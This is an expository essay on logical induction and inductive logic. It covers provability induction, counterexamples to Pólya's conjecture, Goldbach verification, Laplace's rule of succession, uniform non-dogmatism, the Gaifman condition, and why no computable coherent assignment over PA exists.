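Provability induction also applies to sentences that cover many instances. Let φ again be a true Π1 statement, and let f be any computable function, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n). For each n, let B_n be the sentence "ψ(x) holds for every x up to f(n)", which means that φ has no counterexample up to f(n).

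Each B_n is a theorem of PA. The number f(n) may be huge, but it is one particular number, so there are only finitely many cases to check. PA can prove what f(n) equals, prove each case, and prove that there are no other numbers in the range.

The sequence is also efficiently computable. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a sentence can include "f(n)" by writing down the program for f and the number n, without working out the value. With f(n) = 2^(2^n), the tenth sentence covers every number up to 2^1024, which has 309 digits. That sentence fits on one line, even though no computer could check that many cases one by one.

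By provability induction, the price of B_n on day n tends to 1 for every computable f, however fast f grows. So for each f, this price stays above 99 cents after some day. That day depends on f, and the theorem does not guarantee a single day that works for every f.

These high prices don't raise the price of φ to $1 if PA cannot prove φ. Suppose the price of φ converges to 60 cents, so the price of "φ has a counterexample" converges to 40 cents. Once the deductive process has proved B_n, "φ has a counterexample" and "φ has a counterexample, but none up to f(n)" have the same truth value in every plausible world. If their prices on day n kept differing by more than some fixed amount, a trader could repeatedly profit by buying the cheaper one, selling the more expensive one and waiting for the proof of B_n. So the price of "φ has a counterexample, but none up to f(n)" also tends to 40 cents,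 and nearly all the doubt about φ on a late day n concerns counterexamples larger than f(n).

| Sentence, for a true φ that PA cannot prove | Status in PA | Price on day n, as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| ψ(n) | Provable | Tends to 1 |
| φ has no counterexample up to f(n) | Provable | Tends to 1 |
| φ has no counterexample | Independent | Tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 |
| φ has a counterexample, but none up to f(n) | Independent | Tends to 1 minus the limit for φ |

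On any given day, the deductive process has ruled out only some ordinary numbers as counterexamples, so the price may still reflect doubt about the rest. That doubt disappears in the limit, because for every ordinary number k, PA proves that φ has no counterexample up to k, and so the limiting price of "φ has a counterexample up to k" is 0. The 40 cents on "φ has a counterexample" must therefore come entirely from nonstandard models.

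Checking more instances therefore cannot change the limiting price of φ. The limiting price of "the first million instances all hold" is already 1, so the limiting probability of φ given those instances is the limiting price of φ divided by 1, which is still 60%. The same is true of the first trillion instances.

### Consistency and halting

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this reasoning in several theorems of their 2016 paper. One of them, which they call belief in finitistic consistency, concerns the consistency of PA. For any computable f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. This holds even if f is built from the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. However, the limiting price of the statement that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, is still below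 1.

A second theorem extends the result to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than PA. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. But if no string of up to a million symbols is a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, PA can prove that by checking every such string. The check doesn't assume that ZFC's axioms are true. So if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA also eventually gives high prices to the claims that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols.

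Garrabrant and colleagues call these two theorems unimpressive on their own, since an algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy them too. They add a third theorem about inconsistent theories. If an efficiently computable sequence contains only inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. For example, the nth theory could be PA with the extra axiom "prg(n) = 5", where prg is the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2. Finding a contradiction in this theory by direct calculation requires running prg on n, which takes longer and longer as n grows. For large n, the market price of the theory's inconsistency is still close to 1 by day n.

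The same reasoning applies to programs that never stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For any Π1 statement, one can write a program that checks the instances in order and halts if it finds a counterexample. The statement is true exactly when this program never halts.

Suppose an efficiently computable sequence of programs and inputs contains only programs that never halt on their inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable f, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. This follows from provability induction, because PA can refute each sentence by following the program for f(n) steps. But if PA cannot prove that a program runs forever, the probability of "this program halts" converges to a positive number. A logical inductor can therefore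 keep assigning a probability of 0.4 to the program halting eventually, while the probability that it halts within f(n) steps falls to almost 0.

A logical inductor can assign a low probability to a program halting within f(n) steps even if the program halts later. Suppose the nth program in a sequence counts to 2^(2^n) and then stops. The probability assigned on day n to the nth program halting tends to 1, because every program in the sequence halts and PA can prove it. The probability assigned to the nth program halting within n² steps tends to 0, because the program needs more steps than that. Garrabrant and colleagues say that programs that never halt end up in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after a very long time.

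### Pólya's conjecture and a late counterexample

In 1919 George Pólya made a conjecture about the number of prime factors of whole numbers, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, an odd number, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two, an even number. The number 1 has none, which counts as even. As MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture* explains, the conjecture is that for every m from 2 upwards, the numbers from 1 to m with an even number of prime factors do not outnumber those with an odd number. Up to 10, there are five of each. Anyone can check the conjecture for a given m by factorising the numbers up to m, so it is a Π1 statement.

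Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, computed the difference in size between the two groups for every m up to a billion. From 587 to 906,150,255, the numbers with an odd number of prime factors outnumber those with an even number. Between 700 million and 800 million, their lead never falls below 12,701. The two groups are equal at 906,150,256, and those with an even number of prime factors take the lead for the first time at 906,150,257. The conjecture fails for about 305,000 values of m up to a billion, or roughly 0.03%, all between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079.

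Suppose a deductive process checks the conjecture for the value m on day m and releases no other relevant proof. For more than 906 million days, the checks find no counterexample. The price might rise to 90 cents and stay there for almost all of that time. On day 906,150,257, the process refutes the conjecture, so the price must tend to 0.

A trader who had sold one share at 90 cents on each of the 906,150,256 days before the refutation would have made more than $815 million. The market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion forbids only unlimited gains. For the same reason, the price could stay at 90 cents for another thousand days after the refutation, as long as it eventually tended to 0.

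The theorems therefore leave the price open on every day before the refutation. It could be 10 cents or 90 cents, and it does not have to rise as the checks accumulate. Bounded versions of the conjecture don't help to determine it either. For example, the sentence "Pólya's conjecture has no counterexample up to 2^n" is true for n from 1 to 29 and false for every larger n, because the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257, lies between 2^29 and 2^30. Provability induction implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0. But a logical inductor could still price the 30th sentence at 99 cents on day 30, and the 100th at 99 cents on day 100.

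A conjecture can also be disproved before a search finds a counterexample. MathWorld records that C. B. Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture in 1958, and that R. S. Lehman found the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960. If a deductive process produced a general argument like Haselgrove's before it produced a counterexample, the logical inductor's probability for the conjecture would have to tend to 0, even while every instance checked so far was true.

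### How far the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has gone

Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. That limit is more than four billion times the first counterexample to Pólya's conjecture. The computation took about 782 years of single-core processor time, according to the project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. By 2013 the project had double-checked the results up to 4 × 10^17.

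For each even number, the program looked for the pair of primes that contained the smallest possible prime. The largest such prime it needed was 9,781, for the number 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. So every large even number in the range had a pair in which one prime was tiny compared with the number.

*Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports tests on even numbers up to 6 × 10^18 with no counterexample. The tests relied partly on probabilistic methods for identifying primes, which can occasionally mistake a composite number for a prime. Finding a pair of apparent primes this way therefore does not prove that their sum satisfies the conjecture, and a deductive process releases only what it has proved.

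"Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample up to 4 × 10^18" is a theorem of PA, so its limiting price is 1. But the verified range settles only the beginning of any sequence to which provability induction applies. If the nth sentence is "Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample up to 2^n", it settles the first 61 sentences, and if the bound is 2^(2^n) instead, it settles the first five. If the conjecture is true, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 for both sequences. If the first counterexample is 10^30, every sentence is false from the 100th onwards in the first sequence and from the seventh onwards in the second. The price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to 0 for both sequences, and the price of the conjecture itself also tends to 0.

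## Do observed instances support a law about a predicate the axioms leave open?

Checking an instance of an arithmetical statement settles something that PA could already prove. Observation matters more when a statement concerns something outside arithmetic. Suppose we number the ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and add a new predicate B to the language, so that B(n) means "raven n is black". PA has no axioms about B, so it neither proves nor refutes any instance B(n). The law "every raven is black" is the universal statement "for every x, B(x)".

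By non-dogmatism, each B(n) has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Seeing a black raven is therefore informative even to a reasoner with unlimited time to think, and it can change the limiting probability of the law. Since the law implies all its instances, its conditional probability is a simple ratio:

P∞(law | first n instances) = P∞(law) / P∞(first n instances).

If the law's own probability is not 0, each black raven either lowers the denominator and raises the ratio, or leaves both unchanged. The best-known early rule for learning from repeated observations assigns the law probability 0.

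### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace studied repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, θ, and treated every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the ravens, θ is the proportion that are black. If we knew θ, the probability that the first n ravens are all black would be θ^n. Averaging over all values of θ gives

∫ θ^n dθ = 1/(n+1).

The first nine ravens are all black with probability 1/10, and the first ten with probability 1/11. So if the first nine are black, the tenth is black with probability (1/11)/(1/10) = 10/11. In general, Laplace's rule of succession says that after n black ravens, the next one is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2).

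Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 sunrises so far and a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215 for the next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that he immediately warned that the figure applies only to someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) reports that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule anyway.

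The rule gives much less confidence that many more ravens will all be black. After n black ravens, the next k are all black with probability (n+1)/(n+k+1). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) note in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that someone who has seen ten successes in a row should give only a 50% probability to eleven more. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan considered a case with 100 instances examined and 1,000 remaining. The odds are then 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first 100.

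Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n+1), which tends to 0 as n grows. The law covers infinitely many ravens, so it starts with probability 0. No evidence can raise a probability from 0, so the law still has probability 0 after any number of observations. A reasoner who follows the rule is certain from the beginning that some raven is not black. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that the rule's low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

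One response is to settle for a weaker claim, such as "more than 99.9% of ravens are black". Its probability tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate, but the claim allows infinitely many exceptions. Another is to assume that there are only finitely many ravens. The law's probability then starts above 0, but it stays low while most of the ravens are unobserved, and is about 9% in De Morgan's example.

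### Carnap, Haldane and Hintikka

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked from the 1940s onwards on an inductive logic, a system of rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that, to deal with quantified sentences, he first assigned probabilities in languages with names for N individuals and then took limits as N grew. For example, four ravens can be black or not black in 16 combinations, but the number of black ravens can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If these five numbers are equally probable, all four ravens are black with probability 1/5, as under Laplace's rule. For N ravens the probability is 1/(N+1), so the law again has probability 0 in the limit.

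Carnap later described a whole family of methods, which the logician W. E. Johnson had already found in the 1920s. Suppose there are several types of raven, and n_j of the n ravens seen so far were of type j. The next raven is of type j with probability

(n_j + k_j) / (n + k),

where the k_j are positive constants that add up to k. Laplace's rule is the case with two types and both constants equal to 1. After n ravens of one type, the probability that the next is of another type shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. That is too slow to save the law, because these probabilities have an infinite sum, and the probability of never meeting an exception is therefore 0. Changing the constants doesn't help.

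Carnap measured the support for a law by the probability that its next unobserved instance holds. This gives sensible predictions, but the law itself still has probability 0.

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921 to instead reserve some probability for the law from the start. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a specific rule for doing this in 1932. Suppose the law starts with probability 1/2, and the other half is spread according to Laplace's assumption about θ. After n black ravens, the law's probability is (n+1)/(n+2), and the probability that the next raven is an exception is 1/(n+2)². For n = 100, these are about 99% and 1/10,404.

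From 1966 onwards, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed systems that give a similar result from more general principles. In Carnap's family, the probability that the next raven is black depends only on how many ravens we have seen and how many of them were black. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that Hintikka and others also let it depend on how many different types have appeared. While every observed raven is black, "every raven is black" can have a positive probability. Seeing a white raven reduces that probability to 0, but "every raven is black or white" can still have a positive probability. Holm's *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (2013) keeps Carnap's approach but corrects the method as evidence comes in, so that an endless run of uniform evidence has a positive limiting probability.

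Anyone who reserves probability for particular laws must decide which laws should get it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* asks why "all ravens are black" should receive special treatment when "exactly half of ravens are black" does not. Not every value of θ, the proportion of ravens that are black, can have a positive probability, because there are uncountably many values and their probabilities would add up to infinity. The treatise favours giving a positive probability to every value that a program can compute. A logical inductor applies a similar principle to theories.

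### Uniform non-dogmatism

Ordinary non-dogmatism already gives the raven law a positive limiting probability, because PA does not refute it. But that theorem concerns one sentence at a time, and many theories have infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a logical inductor that starts from pure logic and considers the axioms of ZFC. If it gave each axiom a 50% probability, independently of the others, the first n axioms would all hold with probability 1/2^n, and the whole theory would have probability 0.

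The theorem of uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be a computably enumerable sequence of sentences, meaning that some program can list them all. If the background theory is consistent with all of them together, there is a constant ε > 0 such that

P∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n.

To apply this to a theory, let φ_n be the conjunction of its first n axioms. The probability that these axioms all hold is then at least ε for every n. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Abram Demski with first stating this requirement formally, in 2012.

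The proof resembles the one for a single sentence. Suppose there were no such ε. For every k, some sentence on the list would have a limiting price below 1/k dollars. A trader could spend a total of $1 on sentences from the list, buying only when they cost less than 1/k dollars, and would end up with at least k shares, perhaps in several different sentences. Since the theory is consistent, the sentences on the list are all true together in some world that always remains plausible, and in that world the shares are worth at least k dollars. A weighted combination of such traders, like the one in the second proof of non-dogmatism, would exploit the market.

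This works only if the sentences are consistent with each other. If each were consistent only on its own, the trader might never own many shares that pay out in the same world.

### How observations raise the probability of the law

Let a_n be the limiting price of "the first n ravens are all black". As n increases, a_n never rises, because each sentence implies the one before. It also never falls below the limiting price of the law, because the law implies all these sentences. So a_n converges to some positive number a.

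Under a logical inductor's limiting probabilities P∞, after n black ravens the next one is black with probability a_(n+1)/a_n. This ratio tends to 1 because a_n and a_(n+1) both converge to a. As black ravens accumulate, the probability of the law rises from P∞(law) towards P∞(law)/a, but it drops to 0 if a white raven turns up.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows how quickly the predictions improve. Each raven has some probability of being an exception, given that all earlier ravens were black. If the hypothesis of an endless run of black ravens starts with probability w, these probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w), which is about 1.6 for w = 0.20. Under Laplace's rule, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no upper bound.

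These results describe limiting prices. On a particular day the inductor's prices may still be some way from them.

### Why the law cannot become certain

Uniform non-dogmatism also implies that the probability of the law stays below some bound less than 1. The derivation uses a theory that consists of PA, the sentences B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on for every ordinary number, and the sentence "some raven is not black".

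This theory is consistent, though it looks contradictory. The proof uses compactness, the same argument that produced nonstandard models of PA. Any finite set of the theory's sentences mentions only finitely many ravens by number, and those can all be black while a later raven is white. In a model of the whole theory, some raven isn't black, and its number is larger than every ordinary number.

Let φ_n be the sentence "the first n ravens are black, but some raven is not". A program can list these sentences, and the theory makes them all true. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. If the first n ravens are black, then either the law holds or φ_n does, so

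P∞(law | first n instances) = 1 − P∞(φ_n)/a_n ≤ 1 − ε.

The last step holds because a_n is at most 1. The probability of the law therefore can't rise above 1 − ε, however many black ravens are observed. The theorem guarantees that ε is positive but doesn't give its size, so this upper bound could be close to 1 or well below it.

The ceiling also follows from a theorem about conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, with one more sentence added each day, is a logical inductor over PA together with all those sentences. That larger theory still does not prove the law, so by ordinary non-dogmatism the law's probability cannot converge to 1.

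### A numerical example

Suppose that, before any observations, the limiting prices are as follows:

- "every raven is black" has a price of 0.20;
- "some raven is not black, but the first n ravens are" has a price of 0.05 + 0.75/2^n.

For n = 0 the second price is 0.80, so the two prices add up to 1. The numbers are invented, but they are coherent and show how the ceiling works. Adding the two prices gives a_n = 0.25 + 0.75/2^n, and the law's probability after n black ravens is 0.20/a_n.

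| Black ravens seen | Probability of the law | Probability that the next raven is black | Probability of the law if the 0.05 belonged to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |

The law's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.73 after five black ravens, but only to 0.798 after ten. By then, the next raven is already 99.9% likely to be black, and further observations make almost no difference to the law's probability.

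The term 0.75/2^n is the probability of worlds in which the first n ravens are black and some later raven with an ordinary number is not. Each additional black raven halves this term. The 0.05 is the probability of worlds in which every raven with an ordinary number is black and the only exceptions have nonstandard numbers. No observation can rule out any of these worlds, so the ratio of the law's 0.20 to this 0.05 stays at four to one, and the probability of the law tends to 0.80.

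With ε = 0.05, the general bound of 1 − ε would allow the law to reach 0.95. The actual ceiling is 0.8, because only 0.25 of the original probability remains after the observations, and the 0.05 is a fifth of that.

The Gaifman condition requires the law's probability to equal the limit of a_n, which is 0.25, so it would set the 0.05 to 0. Moving the 0.05 to the law removes the ceiling, and the law's probability then tends to 1, as the table's last column shows.

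*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* describes a framework with this feature that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The framework adds empirical predicates such as B to arithmetic and allows only models whose domain is the ordinary numbers. "Every raven" then means raven 0, raven 1, raven 2 and so on, and no others, so a complete list of observations would settle the law. Most people would read a law about ravens this way, but adopting this reading for arithmetic sacrifices some computability.

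The Gaifman condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism, the requirement that every satisfiable sentence (one that is true in some model) have positive probability. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, and show that the condition is compatible with a weaker requirement that still allows a reasoner to learn universal laws in the limit. Logical inductors meet the stronger requirement for sentences consistent with PA.

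### Predicting sequences

The ravens' colours form a sequence of black and not black, which we can write as a string of 1s and 0s. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting such sequences in 1964. Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, runs one chosen by coin tosses. The universal semimeasure M assigns to each finite string σ the probability that the computer's output begins with σ. Strings that short programs can produce therefore get relatively high probabilities, and every computable infinite sequence gets a positive probability. M is called a "semimeasure" because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a string's two possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

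Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices dominate M. They add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, ... about which the background theory has no axioms, one for each bit, and write P∞(σ) for the limiting price of the sentence that the first bits match σ. There is then a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(σ) > C · M(σ) for every finite string σ.

The same C works for strings of every length, so M never gives a sequence of observations more than 1/C times the probability that the logical inductor gives it. The sentences B(0), B(1), B(2), ... can replace the symbols because PA leaves every combination of colours open.

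A logical inductor can therefore learn laws other than "all ravens are black". Suppose that every third raven is white, or that a raven is black exactly when its number is prime. A program can generate either sequence, so M gives it a positive probability, and by domination the logical inductor does too. As observations accumulate, the inductor's probability for the correct colour of the next raven tends to 1, by the same argument as for a sequence of only black ravens.

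Domination also helps when the colours are random. If each raven is independently black with a 70% chance, a good method should learn to give each new raven a 70% probability of being black, though no method can predict every colour. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a theorem showing that predictors converge in this way if they average over many hypotheses, including the true one. The proof relies on such a predictor dominating the true distribution. A logical inductor's limiting prices dominate M, which dominates every computable distribution, so the result extends to them.

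M does not dominate the logical inductor. Let each bit of a sequence record whether a particular sentence of arithmetic is true. By uniform non-dogmatism, the logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of sequences that describe complete, consistent extensions of PA. M gives this set probability 0. A program can approximate M from below by running more and more programs and adding up their contributions. So if M gave the set positive probability, a program with access to random bits could produce such an extension with positive probability, which Garrabrant and colleagues note is impossible. The argument does not apply to the limiting prices, because no program can approximate them from below. A price on a given day may be higher or lower than its limit.

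Domination concerns finite strings of observations, so it guarantees nothing about the law as a sentence. For a sequence predictor, "every raven is black" can only mean the infinite sequence of 1s, whose probability is the limit of the probabilities of its beginnings. In the numerical example, this probability starts at 0.25 and tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate, while the probability of the sentence "for every x, B(x)" starts at 0.20 and tends to 0.80. The worlds that account for this difference are those where the law is false but every raven at an ordinary number is black, so the difference doesn't affect bets about particular ravens. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next million are all black is 99.7%, while the probability of the law is 79.8%.

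## Could another computable method become certain of every true universal statement?

A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of a true Π1 statement that PA cannot prove. This limit might be specific to the logical induction criterion, which counts a trader's gains in worlds with nonstandard numbers, and a different computable method might avoid it. The Gaifman condition is the natural place to start, because any coherent assignment that meets it is certain of every true Π1 statement.

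### What the Gaifman condition requires

In symbols, the condition is

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ... and ψ(n)) as n → ∞.

Haim Gaifman introduced the Gaifman condition in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966. Equivalently, the condition requires the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n instances is true.

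If a coherent assignment over PA meets the condition, it must give probability 1 to every true Π1 statement, because PA proves each instance of the statement and the right-hand side is therefore 1 for every n. It would give probability 1 to the consistency of PA, and to Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true. There would also be no upper bound below 1 on the probability of laws about ravens.

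*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* explains why the condition appeals to inductive logicians. It fits the natural reading of a law as a claim about each member of a sequence. Someone who thinks there are more things than any sequence could list might still accept the condition, reasoning that we only need to reason about the things we come across, which form a sequence. An empiricist might add that no uncertainty should remain once every observation has been made.

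Garrabrant and colleagues list a version of the condition among the properties they want a logical reasoner to have, but say their algorithm cannot meet it.

### Why the condition amounts to truth

The condition has consequences far beyond Π1 statements. Let P be a coherent assignment over PA that meets it. P gives every true Π1 statement probability 1, and it gives every false one probability 0, because PA refutes it. P is therefore also right about the negations of Π1 statements, the Σ1 statements.

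Each instance of the twin prime conjecture is a Σ1 statement, so P assigns it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the conjecture is true, every instance has probability 1. Any finite number of them are then all true with probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition the conjecture also has probability 1. If the conjecture is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does the conjecture, because it implies that instance. Anyone who knew the probability P assigns to the conjecture would therefore know whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

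The same step works for sentences with a third quantifier, then a fourth, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent in PA to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so a finite number of steps is enough for any sentence. P must therefore give probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every sentence that is false of them.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves this theorem by induction on the complexity of sentences. The proof is sound after two corrections to the printed version. First, one of the coherence conditions should have a sum instead of a product. Second, the proof's first step relies only on PA's ability to prove true Σ1 statements, but the Gaifman condition is already necessary there because PA does not refute every false Σ1 statement.

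The argument is older than the paper. In a mailing-list discussion that Laurent (2013) opened with *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, Abram Demski, who had been working on probability distributions over logical sentences, gave the same induction on the number of quantifiers. According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Gaifman and Marc Snir had essentially stated the main consequence in 1982, without a proof.

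Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If some formula did, Gödel's methods would give a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not apply to it, so the formula would be wrong about that sentence. So if P meets the Gaifman condition, arithmetic cannot define P, because "φ has probability 1" would then define truth.

Arithmetic can define the limiting prices of any computable market. "The price of φ tends to 1" means that for every k there is a day m such that, on every day n after m, P_n(φ) is above 1 − 1/k. This condition involves only numbers and the output of a program, so a formula of arithmetic can express it. Therefore, no computable sequence of prices converges to a coherent assignment over PA that meets the Gaifman condition.

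Gaifman and Snir proposed a way to accommodate this. In their framework, a probability function is determined by the values it gives to sentences such as "raven 5 is black and raven 8 is not", which contain no quantifiers and no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. They suggested calling the whole function definable if arithmetic can define its values on these simple sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that the definable part of the function gives no probabilities to mathematical hypotheses, which were the reason for including arithmetic.

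### Certainty about Π1 statements alone

The proof above used the Gaifman condition once for each quantifier. A designer might want only the first use, which gives certainty about every true Π1 statement.

A quick argument seems to rule this out as well. For any computable method, Gödel's technique produces a sentence G that is true exactly when the method's probability for G does not tend to 1. If the probability tends to 1, G is false and the method becomes certain of a falsehood. Otherwise, G is true and the method never becomes certain of it.

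The argument is valid, but it shows only that no computable method becomes certain of all truths and no falsehoods. G is the statement that there is a k such that for every day m there is a later day on which the probability of G is at most 1 − 1/k. Because G has three layers of quantifiers, a method that is guaranteed to become certain of true Π1 statements need not become certain of G.

Getting from Π1 statements to G would require applying the condition repeatedly, each time treating the previous results as established. Suppose a procedure answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and is never wrong. We can define a second procedure that keeps the first one's answers and also answers "true" to a universal statement whenever the first answers "true" to every instance. The second procedure is never wrong either, and defining it creates no paradox. But it depends on infinitely many answers from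 the first, and a third built on the second would be even harder to compute. The contradiction arises only if a single computable method must give the answers of all these procedures.

A program can carry out the first of these steps in the limit. Given a Π1 statement, it checks ψ(n) on day n. If it has found no counterexample so far, it assigns the statement probability 1 − 1/(n+2); otherwise it assigns 0. Its probabilities therefore tend to 1 for every true Π1 statement and to 0 for every false one. For Pólya's conjecture, the probability would rise almost to 1 over more than 906 million days before dropping to 0.

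This method of believing until refuted needs no proofs or traders, and in the limit it is right about the consistency of PA, where a logical inductor remains uncertain. The selling strategy from the proof of non-dogmatism would exploit it, so it is not a logical inductor. But the trader would gain only in worlds where a nonstandard number encodes a proof of a contradiction, and someone who cares only about the ordinary numbers would not count those gains.

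The difficulty starts when the method has to assign probabilities to other sentences too, and to do so coherently.

### Why no coherent assignment is computable

An assignment P is computable if a single program can compute any sentence's probability to within any given margin of error. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that no coherent assignment over PA is computable, whether or not it meets the Gaifman condition.

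The proof uses the probabilities to build a complete consistent extension of PA, which is a set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems, contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ, and contains no contradiction. The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems is not enough to prove that no program can compute a coherent assignment. A coherent assignment gives every theorem probability 1, but it may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA doesn't prove, so knowing the probabilities would not necessarily identify the theorems.

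A program goes through all sentences in order and chooses either the sentence or its negation each time. It keeps the probability that all its choices so far are true above 0. Suppose this probability is 0.3 and the next sentence is φ. By coherence, the probability that the earlier choices and φ are all true and the probability that the earlier choices are true and φ is false add up to 0.3, so at least one of them is positive. The program computes both more and more accurately until it has established that one is above 0, then makes the corresponding choice. It never has to establish that a probability is exactly 0, which it might be unable to do.

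The resulting set is complete because the program decides every sentence. It is also consistent with PA. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the chosen sentences, and coherence would then require their conjunction to have probability 0, but the program has kept that probability positive.

However, no program can compute a complete consistent extension of PA. Suppose one could, and call the extension T. We could then write a program d that takes the text of any program e and looks up whether T contains the sentence "e, run on its own text, outputs 0". If T contains this sentence, d outputs 1, and otherwise d outputs 0. Now run d on its own text:

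- If d outputs 0, PA can prove this by tracing the run, so T contains "d, run on its own text, outputs 0". But then d outputs 1.
- If d outputs 1, PA can prove that it does not output 0, so T does not contain the sentence. But then d outputs 0.

Both cases are impossible, so T is not computable, and neither is P.

This does not rule out logical inductors, because their prices are coherent only in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), which studies probabilities for claims about computations that need too many resources to run, also requires an algorithm's successive outputs to converge to a coherent assignment.

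Assignments that a program can approach in this way are limit-computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that coherent ones exist by a simpler construction than logical induction. The construction goes through the sentences one at a time, adding each to PA unless it contradicts what is already there. A program can guess the result by assuming that each sentence causes no contradiction and revising its choices when it finds one. Each choice eventually settles, and the limit gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. Such an assignment can't learn from evidence, so the paper also mixes several of them with different weights. It still describes limit-computability as too weak to be of much use.

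### The same argument with a halting oracle

A limit-computable assignment can be coherent, and the method of believing until refuted shows that one can be certain of every true Π1 statement. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* does not address whether a single limit-computable assignment can have both properties, but its argument can be extended to show that none can. The derivation below adds only standard facts about computability.

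The proof uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. No program can do this, but we can ask what a program could compute if it had such a device. Suppose P is coherent over PA and limit-computable, and gives every true Π1 statement probability 1.

We first show that a program with the oracle can compute P. Let P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), ... be the computable guesses that converge to P(φ), and suppose we want the limit to within 0.01. For N = 1, 2, 3, ..., the program uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later guess more than 0.01 away from P_N(φ) would ever halt. Because the guesses converge, the oracle's answer is "no" for some N. All later guesses then lie within 0.01 of P_N(φ), and so does their limit. The same method works for any other margin.

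The program can now build a complete consistent extension T of PA as before, but this time T also contains every true Π1 statement. The negation of such a statement has probability 0, so adding it would reduce the probability of the chosen sentences to 0, which the program never allows.

Next, we need T to contain the correct output of every finished run of a program that uses the oracle. A finished run has finitely many steps, so it queries the oracle finitely many times. If the oracle answered that some program halts, PA can prove this by tracing that program until it stops. If the oracle answered that a program never halts, the answer is a true Π1 statement, since one can check for each n that the program is still running after n steps. PA may not be able to prove it, but T contains it. PA can derive the run's output from these answers, and T contains everything that follows from its own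 sentences and PA, so it contains the output.

Finally, let d be a program that uses the oracle to compute T. Given the text of a program e, d checks whether T contains the sentence "e, run on its own text with the oracle, outputs 0", and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if not. It always finishes, because T decides every sentence. Running d on its own text gives the same contradiction as before. If d outputs 0, T contains the sentence, so d outputs 1. If d outputs 1, T contains the negation, so d outputs 0.

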